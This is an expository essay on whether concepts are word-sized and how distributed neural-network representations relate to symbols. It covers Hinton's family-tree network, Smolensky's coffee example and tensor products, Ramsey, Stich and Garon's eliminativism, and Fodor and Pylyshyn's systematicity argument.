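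All of this is evidence against thoughts being made of English words, but they could still be made of concepts the size of English words, as Hofstadter proposed. Someone who can no longer say or understand "waterfall" may still have the concept. Fedorenko and her co-authors leave open whether thought relies on symbols, connectionist representations or both.

Their account of why languages have the words they do is more of a problem for the word-size view. A vocabulary has to be small enough to learn and precise enough to be useful, and they cite studies of words for relatives, colours and seasons which find that languages come close to the best available balance between the two. English, for example, has one common word for a mother's mother and a father's mother. English-speaking children can tell their two grandmothers apart, but a separate word for each would usually not be worth the trouble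 of learning. If vocabulary is a compromise like this, the boundaries between words partly reflect the effort of communicating. People who share a kitchen or a laboratory will also coin words for distinctions that others can draw but rarely need to mention.

Watumull (2024) disputes the view that language is mainly for communication. *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* argues that language creates thoughts and that its main use is communicating with oneself. The argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, which doesn't by itself explain how someone with almost no working language can solve a logic problem. Neuroscientists also dispute where the language areas end. Fedorenko and colleagues list among their publications a reply to the claim that language is widely distributed throughout the brain. If that claim were right, inactivity in a few regions would show less than it seems to.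 The evidence from patients would be harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on knowing where the language areas end.

### A language of thought without English

People might think in something like a language without thinking in English. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue in *The best game in town* that they do, using evidence from areas where spoken language should help least, including vision, the reasoning of infants and animals, and fast automatic judgements in adults. They allow that the mind also uses images, associations and perhaps formats like those of deep neural networks.

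They characterise a language of thought by six properties, though they don't insist that every such system has all of them. Its representations have separable parts, so you can remove "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest alone, which you can't do with a picture of a pink square. A part keeps its identity whatever its role, as John does whether he loves or is loved. Predicates apply to things to yield something true or false. The system has symbols for "not", "or" and "if". Inferences run automatically on the form of the representations. Finally, a symbol can stand for an abstract category, such as bottles, without specifying any particular shape or colour. They expect these properties to occur together, so finding some of them in a creature makes the others more likely.

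Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some minds without language have some of these properties but doubts that they have them all. She finds no good evidence that animals or young children reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". For example, when a grape is hidden in one of two cups, an ape that sees that the first cup is empty will often reach for the second. It may have inferred that the grape is there, or it may just avoid empty cups and try whatever is left.

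In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues more broadly that human thinking itself fits the predictions poorly. He disputes that thoughts have separable parts and that these parts stay constant across roles, as well as that thought uses logical symbols. For example, a green apple has green skin, but a green pen may be a black pen with green ink. If the concept of green changes with what it is combined with, there may be no single part that people carry from one thought to the next. A defender could reply that the part stays the same and that people work out the rest from what they know about apples and pens. We can't decide between these accounts from the word alone, because it is "green" in both cases.

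Chalmers (2023), in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, thinks the target article defends the less contested half of Fodor's position, the claim that thought uses structured representations. Many people, Chalmers among them, don't object to that claim but reject the idea that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. Connectionists disputed the manipulation of symbols, and Chalmers thinks the article does nothing to settle that dispute.

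The objection matters less for the size of concepts, because none of the six properties determines how large a concept is. A symbol for bottles, for the neck of a bottle, or for everything a Chinese speaker calls *ping* would each qualify as a separable part. Vocabulary gives some guidance, since people who use a short word every day very probably share a way of grouping things that they find worth mentioning. But we can't tell from the word whether the grouping is built from finer parts, and a missing word is poor evidence that people lack the concept.

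## How can a concept be a pattern over many units, and can it still be picked out?

Connectionists in the 1980s proposed that the grouping behind a word like "bottle" is a pattern of activity over many units, and they could build this into a machine. In Hinton and colleagues' 1986 account, each active unit stands for a microfeature, and each connection acts as a small, fallible rule of inference, such as "if it has feathers, it probably flies". A concept is a pattern that fits these rules better than any slightly different pattern would. When something activates part of the pattern, the connections activate the rest.

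Human memory seems to work in a similar way. Someone who hears the clues "actor", "intelligent" and "politician" may think of a particular person at once, even if one of the clues is wrong. While a concept's pattern is inactive, the concept remains only as connection strengths. Each connection also helps produce many other patterns, so the concept has no storage place of its own. Remembering and inventing are not sharply distinct either, since a pattern may be stable because the network was trained on it or only as a by-product of several other patterns.

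### Large zones and accurate positions

Hinton and colleagues argued that a group of units that each respond to many things can be more precise than a group of units that each respond to one thing. Suppose a network has 100 units for representing the position of a dot on a sheet of paper. A designer could divide the sheet into a ten-by-ten grid and give each square its own unit. A dot that moves straight across the sheet passes through ten squares, so the network can distinguish ten positions along the way. Doubling that to twenty would take 400 units.

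The alternative is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a large zone and the zones overlap. Suppose the 100 zones are circles with randomly placed centres, each with a radius one fifth of the sheet's width. A dot near the middle activates about a dozen units. The set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens nearly 70 times on an average trip across the middle of the sheet.

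The general formula comes from counting those edges. The dot's path cuts every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. The number of such zones is proportional to the number of units, n, and to the radius, r, so accuracy is proportional to n × r. For something that varies in k ways rather than two, accuracy is proportional to

n × r^(k−1).

Hinton and colleagues give the example of a type of edge in three-dimensional space that varies in six ways. For such an edge, doubling the radius makes the code 2^5, or 32, times as accurate.

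Zones can also be too large. If two dots lie inside many of the same zones, the active units don't show where each dot is, so the zones should be no wider than the usual distance between things present at the same time. Because neighbouring positions activate nearly the same units, coarse coding works well only when those positions should have similar effects.

A unit can respond to a set of concepts much as it responds to a zone on a sheet of paper. One unit might be active for everything loud, another for everything made of water and another for everything that falls. A waterfall is then one of the few things that activate all three.

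Some sets are more useful than others. Hinton and colleagues describe a toy vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. A unit that adds up a score for each letter can't detect just the words. Together, the two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so their combined scores must be equal, and the unit can't put both words above its threshold and both non-words below it. Units for the pairs "wi" and "le" can distinguish the words from the non-words. Single letters are too small for this task and whole words are larger than necessary, so the best size of pattern for a unit to detect depends partly on what the network has to do.

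### What one ape's tastes suggest about another's

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations makes this generalisation automatically. Learning the fact changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees, and many of those units are also active for gorillas. In a local code, only the chimpanzee unit's connections would change, and the designer would have to add a process to spread activity to similar concepts.

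Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. It can handle this sensibly if each ape's pattern has one part that all apes share and another that distinguishes the species. Learning that chimpanzees like onions at first strengthens the connections from both parts of the chimpanzee pattern. Learning about the other apes then undoes the change for the shared part, so the liking for onions stays attached mainly to the part specific to chimpanzees.

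The shared part is in effect a representation of apes, and it uses fewer units than the representation of chimpanzees that contains it. A more general concept, such as mammal, would use fewer still. This suggests how a network could represent Hofstadter's list, which runs from a publication down to one man's copy of a newspaper. It also suggests how the symbol for an instance could split off from the symbol for its class, since small changes to a network's weights can turn one stable pattern into two.

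Splitting a concept is harder in a local code, which needs a spare unit with suitable connections for each new concept. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that even one of them is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million.

### Two families of twelve

In these examples a designer has already given similar animals similar patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, asked whether a network could find suitable patterns by itself. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and the other of twelve Italians. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts about them. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to activate the output units for the right people, here Colin's two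 aunts.

The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so it didn't indicate which people were similar. Colin's input was no more like his sister's than like any Italian's. Hinton compared this to words such as "uncle" and "aunt", which don't look alike even though their meanings are close. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units (units between input and output), and the relationship units fed into another six. Activity then passed through two more layers to the output.

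Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After 1,500 passes through the facts, he examined the weights leading into the six hidden units that encoded people. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nationality did not affect most of the units, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in their family trees had very similar patterns of activity.

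None of the six units encoded a person's sex, although English has very common words for it. According to Hinton, the task made this information redundant. Relationships such as "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, whoever the question is about, and one of the hidden units for relationships did encode the answer's sex. If he had included "spouse", which leaves the answer's sex open, encoding the sex of the person in the question would have been more useful.

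He then tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in another that started from different random weights. Eight tests are very few, but the result is more impressive than it looks because the network had never seen the people in these questions paired with the right answers. It had seen them paired with other people, so a method that relied on direct correlations would have done badly. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported that a different method generalised better on family relationships than any earlier published method.

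The experiment supports the claim that a concept can have parts that no designer chose. It is weaker evidence that the parts are finer than words, since "nationality", "generation" and "branch" are all words. Hinton avoided asking whether the network understood a property such as being old. A researcher can list the people for whom a unit is active, and a good set of units divides people in ways that make the facts easy to state. The divisions came from regularities in the task, and the training did not depend on whether English had names for them.

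### Below the concepts people use

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) turned this approach into a general hypothesis about the mind. A beginner in physics consciously follows rules like "energy is conserved", which are made of concepts the beginner can name. An expert often sees the answer without consciously going through any rules. Traditional cognitive science assumed that the expert follows similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposed that intuition instead works at a lower level, where the basic items are the activities of single units, and that each consciously used concept corresponds to a complex pattern over many of them.

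One of his examples is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses. People describe the task with words such as "go" and "went". The network's units stood for features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" was a large pattern over these units. These features are finer than the word "go", but they are parts of its sound, so they don't show whether its meaning has parts.

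The most controversial part of the hypothesis is Smolensky's claim that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally possible only at the level of units. He thought an account in terms of concepts could still be useful, but would be incomplete or only approximately right. He aimed to state this view clearly rather than to prove it, and expected a serious test to be at least a decade away.

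Many children correctly say "went" at first and later say "goed". This is puzzling if they have stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", because learning more verbs shouldn't make them lose it. In a network, the connections that produce "went" also produce the other past tenses. These connections may produce "went" correctly while the child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, but fail once many regular verbs have strengthened the connections for "-ed". The child then needs much more practice before "went" becomes reliable again. But a defender of rules can say that the new rule for "-ed" temporarily overrides the old one, so we can't tell from the errors alone which account is right.

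### Coffee without the cup

Smolensky used an example from Pylyshyn to show what picking out a concept might involve. Pylyshyn had suggested at a 1984 meeting that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked through this with made-up features. If 1 means that a feature is active and 0 that it is not, the subtraction looks like this:

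| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference represents coffee as it appears in a cup. The curved sides come from the cup's shape, and the contact with porcelain depends on both the coffee and the cup. We could equally well start with a can of coffee, a coffee tree or a man who has drunk some coffee. The can might leave dry brown grounds, and the tree might leave berries. None of these results is more truly the concept of coffee than the others.

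The result also depends on what we subtract. If we took the cup with coffee and subtracted coffee without a cup, "brown liquid touching porcelain" would again remain, but now as part of the concept of a cup. The feature belongs to the combination of cup and coffee, and we can't learn that from either subtraction.

Smolensky thought that the different coffee patterns resemble one another as members of a family do. Their shared features give them similar effects on the rest of the network, so they can largely function as a single symbol even though, unlike the occurrences of a classical symbol, they are not identical. He said that a classical symbol's context consists of the other symbols around it, while a connectionist symbol has its context inside it. He refers readers here to Hofstadter, who had supposed that one symbol can be active in different ways on different occasions.

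Smolensky admitted that his features were not really below the level of concepts. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" is made of familiar words, but he thought such features were fine-grained enough for his purpose. The example shows how a word-sized concept could vary with its context. It can't show that brains or networks build the concept from smaller pieces, since Smolensky chose the pieces. It also leaves open whether variable patterns can combine as reliably as fixed symbols. An objection on this point led Smolensky to develop a method based on tensor products.

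### Many facts in the same weights

Tim van Gelder, who preferred the stronger sense of "distributed", thought that the difference between distributed and symbolic representation goes deeper than the number of units. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, argues that the essence of distribution is superposition, meaning that several contents share the same space, so that one state of a system represents all of them at once. (Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" in a related sense, for features with overlapping directions.)

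A network with two input units and one output unit can store two facts in the same weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, initially zero, and adds the results. To store the fact that the input (1, 1) should get a positive answer, a designer adds (1, 1) to the weights. To store the fact that (1, −1) should get a negative answer, the designer subtracts (1, −1), which is the same as adding (−1, 1). The weights are now (0, 2), which give the right answers, 2 and −2. Neither fact has a weight of its own, because the contributions to the first weight cancelled out and the second weight produces both answers.

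A classical system would store the two facts as separate expressions. Van Gelder concluded that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with both symbolic schemes and mental images, as cognitive scientists usually define them. In the abstract of *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990), he notes that many people had assumed the opposite, that distribution is a matter of implementation and that designers can build symbolic mechanisms out of distributed parts.

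A list with two entries perfectly predicts the tiny network's behaviour on the two inputs it was trained on, and someone who cared only about those inputs could treat the weights as hardware for the list. But the network also gives the answer 2 for the input (0, 1), which has no entry in the list. Whether distribution is only implementation therefore depends on whether a description in symbols captures everything we want to explain about the system, which shared weights alone don't settle.

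The connectionists disagreed about how much to concede. Hinton and colleagues were willing to call distributed representations an implementation. Smolensky thought connectionism would be defeated if a symbolic program turned out to give an exact and complete account at the level of concepts. Eliasmith and Bechtel similarly warn that a connectionist who merely implements a symbol system has admitted that nothing is gained by looking below the symbols. More recently, Boleda argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that neither side won, because language models can form both graded and category-like representations and use both.

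Units that each help store many concepts can still produce a distinct pattern of activity for each one. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to produce the meanings of twenty three-letter words, where a "meaning" was a random selection from thirty units. All the information passed through twenty intermediate units, each of which helped with many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing an intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable, but no word was completely lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Some people with brain damage make a similar mistake when they see "peach" and say "apricot".

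The researchers also damaged a trained network by adding noise to its connections, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out, although the words' meanings were unrelated. Retraining removed noise from weights that all the words shared. In a network with a separate unit for each word, performance on the left-out words would not have improved.

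### Where is the belief that dogs have fur?

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain connectionist models of memory with shared storage are right, beliefs do not exist. They did not claim that the models are right.

Their argument starts from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. A man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A detective may know that a hotel is closed and that a train is out of service, either of which would show that the butler is lying. We assume that the detective may have used only one of these beliefs to catch the lie, even if we can't tell which. Beliefs in this sense are separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can affect what the person thinks or does without the others having any effect.

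Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which was trained to be close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. After training, it also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had never seen. The input codes for dogs, cats and fish overlap equally, so these codes alone didn't make cats more like dogs than like fish.

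Network A has the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no part of it that represents this proposition alone. Every answer depends on many weights, each of which affects many other answers. They also trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur played a part when the network answered a question. If human memory works like this, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat.

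The comparison between the networks is weaker than it seems, because training by backpropagation normally starts from random weights. Two networks that learned the same sixteen propositions could also end up with very different weights. To find out what the seventeenth proposition changed, one would have to start both networks from the same weights or add the proposition to a copy of Network A.

The argument is also about whole propositions, which are larger than the concepts Hofstadter had in mind. A network could lack separate beliefs and still have word-sized concepts. In Network A, the researchers supplied these concepts in the input, using eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, so that "dogs" had the same code in "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws". Network A therefore doesn't show whether a network would form such concepts by itself.

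Some critics reject the inference that if the mind is such a network, there are no beliefs. Bogdan (2015) denies that everyday talk about beliefs assumes any particular architecture of the mind, and sees it as a social practice of sharing and using information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday picture of middle-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables. Ramsey and colleagues would agree that a new theory can replace an old one without showing that its objects don't exist, as Copernicus's theory did with the planets. They think beliefs are different because nothing in the network could be identified with them.

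Other critics say that something in the network does fit. A computer may scatter a sentence across its memory so that nobody can find it by casual inspection, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. The network's weights may contain similar hidden units of storage. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such units would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critics have to show that such a discovery is likely.

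The tiny network with weights (0, 2) suggests that one fact can sometimes be removed without harming another stored in the same weights. Subtracting (1, 1) from the weights leaves (−1, 1). The network then loses its fact about (1, 1), giving the answer 0, but still gives −2 to (1, −1). This works perfectly only because the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning that their products, 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1), add up to zero. If the inputs had been similar, removing one fact would have changed the answer to the other. But similarity also lets a network extend a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas. So in simple networks of this kind, facts become harder to remove separately as the network generalises more from one to another. Network A has hidden units that don't simply add, so the same subtraction might not work there.

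### Separate in storage or in activity

Another reply is that the belief is found in the network's activity instead of in its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activity levels of 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent. We can treat these four numbers as a point in four-dimensional space. A different proposition normally produces a different point, and critics suggested that the point is the network's representation of the proposition.

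Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they are not using them. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials rarely think about it, whereas the hidden units have only one pattern of activity at a time. Critics then proposed that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when the question comes up, just as sugar is soluble while it is dry. The network has this disposition all the time. But the same weights give it all its dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one was at work and another was not, as we can with the detective's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

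The points may still be arranged in a useful way. Hinton's network represented English and Italian people in the same family position with similar patterns, and inputs that require similar answers often cluster like this. Network A's output unit also divides the space. It multiplies each of the four hidden activities by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. Its output is above one half when the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form the four-dimensional equivalent of a plane. Because training succeeded, all ten true propositions lie on one side of this plane and all six false ones lie on the other.

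This plane separates truths from falsehoods, but it doesn't separate "Dogs have fur" from "Dogs have paws". A plane with "Dogs have fur" alone on one side must exist in the sixteen-dimensional input space, because each input code is a corner of a cube and a plane can cut off any single corner. But it exists even before the network has learned anything, so the existence of such a plane is very weak evidence of a belief.

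The two sides therefore need different kinds of separateness. Ramsey and colleagues need beliefs to be separate in storage and in their effects, so that a person can lose one alone or use one while another stays idle. Clusters and planes show only that patterns are separate in activity, so someone who measures the units can tell them apart. Hofstadter's concepts need less separateness than Ramsey's beliefs, since his symbols share neurons and are never active alone. But being able to draw a plane between two patterns is not enough, because an active symbol has to affect what happens next. The plane between truths and falsehoods meets this condition, since the network's answer depends on which side of it a point falls on. A plane between dogs and cats would meet it only if some later part of the network responded to the difference.

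## Can distributed patterns combine the way symbols do?

A network can have one pattern for dogs and another for cats and still be unable to represent that dogs chase cats. To do that, it has to combine the patterns in a way that records which animal does the chasing, as word order does in a written sentence. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought, like a sentence, must have parts that the thinker can rearrange, and that a network without such parts can't be a model of the mind. If they were right, Hofstadter's active symbols would have to work like classical symbols whenever people think with them, however many neurons the symbols share.

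### The symbol hypothesis

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, defined the kind of symbol that Hofstadter would later call passive. The lecture describes a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. The symbols in an expression are physically related in some way, such as one coming after another. A physical symbol system contains a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

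Expressions get their meaning from what the system can do with them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. In a program that runs a canal, for example, "lock 3" designates a lock if the program can use the expression to open the lock's gates or check its water level. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out.

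Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to be intelligent. By "necessary" they meant that any intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for even though some diseases have other causes. They accepted that their hypothesis might be false, but an intelligent neural network would refute it only if someone analysed the network and found no symbols in it.

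The hypothesis doesn't specify how large the symbols are. Newell and Simon allow a symbol to designate any expression, so one symbol could stand for a waterfall and another for a whole page about waterfalls. They care about a symbol's role, which is to keep its identity and combine with others by rules.

### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for symbols rests on systematicity, the fact that a thinker who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. Their argument runs as follows:

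1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John.
2. This holds for so many thoughts that it can't be an accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. Classical symbols explain it. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in the same kind of arrangement, so whoever has the means for one has the means for the other.
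4. The representations in a network either have parts of this kind, which the network's processes respond to, or they don't.
5. If they don't, the network gives no reason why people who can think one of the thoughts can always think the other.
6. If they do, the network is only a way of building a classical symbol system, as transistors are, and is no alternative to one.

Connectionists therefore face what *Systematicity redux* describes as a dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that networks could replace symbols in psychology, but they had no objection to networks as a theory of the brain's hardware.

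Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate systematicity by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can also say the other. But people do learn vocabulary roughly the way the phrase book teaches sentences, one item at a time, so someone can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is.

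This difference gives a rough way to measure the parts of thought. If knowing one item lets people understand others, the items probably share parts, but if people have to learn each item separately, the items may themselves be the smallest parts. By that test, the parts are about the size of words. The conifer example also shows how rough the test is, since anyone who knows the words "deciduous" and "conifer" can work out the phrase. And a word's meaning might have finer parts that don't help much in guessing what another word means.

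An older argument for symbols appealed to productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists had rejected this argument because people soon get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to reject because it concerns short, ordinary thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected it to extend to animals as well, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

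Some philosophers reply that systematicity needs no explanation because it is part of what "thought" means. They say we wouldn't credit a creature with the thought that John loves Mary if it couldn't also think that Mary loves John. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, answers by defining a pseudothought as a state that would be a thought if its owner could also think the rearrangements. We would still need to explain why people have a great many thoughts and apparently no pseudothoughts.

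Evolution might be the explanation for a simple animal. Lormand imagines an insect that can represent only that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near, and natural selection could plausibly have given it a separate unit for each. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from one person to the next, so evolution can't have supplied them one by one. It could have supplied a general way of combining concepts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would call that a system of symbols.

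A network could have units for things in roles, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient", an idea that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in Hinton's work. Such units distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But the binding problem returns when someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, because the same units would be active if that person believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Units for more specific roles, such as "agent of loving Mary", would prevent the confusion, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The units also don't explain systematicity. "John as agent" and "John as patient" have nothing in common except the labels a designer has given them, so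 a network could easily have one without the other.

All of this counts against networks in which each representation is a single unit. Lormand points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn devote little more than one sentence in a footnote to extending the argument to patterns over many units.

### Multiplying names by roles

*Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) explains and defends Smolensky's way of combining patterns. To represent "John as agent", the network starts with a pattern for John and a pattern for the role of agent. The numbers in each pattern can be what Smolensky calls subsymbols, the activities of single units below the level of the concept. The network multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in the other, and the resulting grid is their tensor product. It then adds up the tensor products for all the roles in the thought.

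Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), agent (0.6, 0.8) and patient (0.8, −0.6). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both thoughts. (In a full version, loving would fill a role of its own, and the patterns for roles would need at least three numbers.) The grids have two rows each:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
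| "John loves Mary" (the sum of these) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| "Mary loves John" | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Exchanging the names gives a different grid, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts. It can also recover the names from the grid. To recover the agent in "John loves Mary", it multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the agent pattern and adds the products. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the pattern for John. The same calculation on "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary.

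Recovery is exact because the patterns for agent and patient are orthogonal, as were the inputs whose facts could be removed separately from shared weights. If the patient pattern were (1, 0) instead, asking for the agent of "John loves Mary" would return (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with a good deal of Mary.

No single entry in these grids represents John. The top left entry is 0.6 when John loves Mary and 0.8 when Mary loves John, and neither number appears in John's own pattern. The top row represents only John, but only because his pattern uses just one unit. If we distribute the names as well, making John (0.6, 0.8) and Mary (0.8, −0.6), "John loves Mary" becomes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both names now contribute to every entry, and each zero is the sum of 0.48 from John and −0.48 from Mary. Multiplying the grid by the agent pattern still returns (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for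 John.

In Smolensky's network, one set of units holds the pattern for a name or other filler, a second set holds the pattern for a role, and a third set, the binding units, adds up the products of fillers and roles. Anyone with this network in their head and patterns for John, Mary and the two roles could represent John loving Mary, Mary loving John, and either of them loving themselves. The same method would represent a frozen waterfall and a flooded river without confusing which is frozen and which is flooded, by multiplying the pattern for each thing by the pattern for its condition.

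The method needs many units. If the patterns for fillers have 100 numbers and those for roles have 10, the network needs 1,000 binding units. The grid for "John loves Mary" can itself be a filler in "Bill hopes that John loves Mary", but this takes 10,000 units, and each further level of embedding multiplies the number by ten. People easily follow Fodor and Pylyshyn's nursery-rhyme example about a dog that chased a cat, which ate a rat, which lived in the house that Jack built. A tensor-product network would probably have to process such a sentence a phrase or two at a time.

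### Is John in the grid?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a reply to Smolensky that first appeared in 1990. Aydede reports their reasons in *Language of Thought*. They count one expression as a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. For example, nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". But when the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is active, John's pattern, (0.6, 0.8), need not be active anywhere. A pattern that isn't active can't cause anything, so they concluded that the network's processes can't respond to it, and that the grid could at most represent a structure without having one.

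Recovering John's pattern seems to answer this, since the rest of the network can then respond to it. But Fodor and McLaughlin could say that only the recovered pattern affects what the network does next, and that the grid only stored it. The answer would be better if the network could reason with the grid directly, without extracting any names.

Distributed patterns can combine the way symbols do in simple cases. For example, if John is married to Mary, then Mary is married to John, and this inference is valid whatever the names are. Using the patterns in the table, the network can make this inference by replacing the two numbers in each row, x and y, with 0.96x + 0.28y and 0.28x − 0.96y. This turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, −0.6) and vice versa, which swaps the agent and the patient. The same four weights work for any pair of names, including names added later. John's pattern never appears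 on its own, but it still affects the result, because replacing his contribution to the grid with Bill's would make the conclusion about Bill.

One easy inference doesn't show that a network could carry out a long argument this way. In 1997, Aydede thought nobody yet knew whether a network could respond to structure in general without explicit parts, though he reported that Chalmers claimed to have demonstrated this with a working model.

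Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a grid has no unique set of parts. The grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) came from distributed names and roles, but a network in which John and agent are both (1, 0), and Mary and patient are both (0, 1), would produce the same grid. Guarini replies that written symbols have the same problem. The letters of "Jack loves Jill" could be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical machine avoids this only because its designers built it to treat spaces as boundaries. A tensor-product network likewise has its patterns for names and roles built in. This seems right, but the ambiguity still matters to anyone studying a network from outside, who sees the grid and has to guess the patterns.

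Their remaining complaint was that Smolensky could just as easily have built a network that can represent John loving Mary only if it can represent something unrelated, such as *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that this is true of connectionist networks as a class but false of tensor-product networks, which can use any filler in any role. Classical machines as a class have the same problem, because a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may come only before a verb. The machine would still manipulate symbols, but it couldn't represent that Mary loves John. Both sides need an extra assumption about how freely the parts combine.

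It is less clear whether Smolensky has found an alternative to symbols or a new kind of symbol. Guarini thinks that a network implements a classical system only if the classical description is a complete and exact account of what happens, as a program in Pascal is for the computer running it. Since the grids don't contain the names as constituents, he denies that the classical description is exact. Aydede thinks a system has a language of thought if its representations have a structure that determines their meaning and its processes respond to that structure. It doesn't matter to him how the designer achieved this, or whether the parts lie side by side. Lormand also argues that tensor products have syntactic structure. The disagreement is mostly about how to define "classical". Under either definition, John can be spread over many units and overlap with Mary, and still take part in thoughts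 as a single concept.

*Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* (Martin and Doumas, 2019) argues that a brain that combined concepts by multiplying could not combine ideas as people do. The numbers in the table suggest one difficulty. We can measure how similar two grids are by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For "John as agent" and "Mary as agent" the total is zero, which means no similarity, although both people are doing the same thing. People presumably notice this similarity, so a network that multiplied patterns would need some other way of detecting it.

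### Networks that nobody built to combine

Smolensky's network is systematic because he designed it to be. Nobody gives a modern language model a list of roles, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models now behave in the ways that used to count as evidence for symbols in people.

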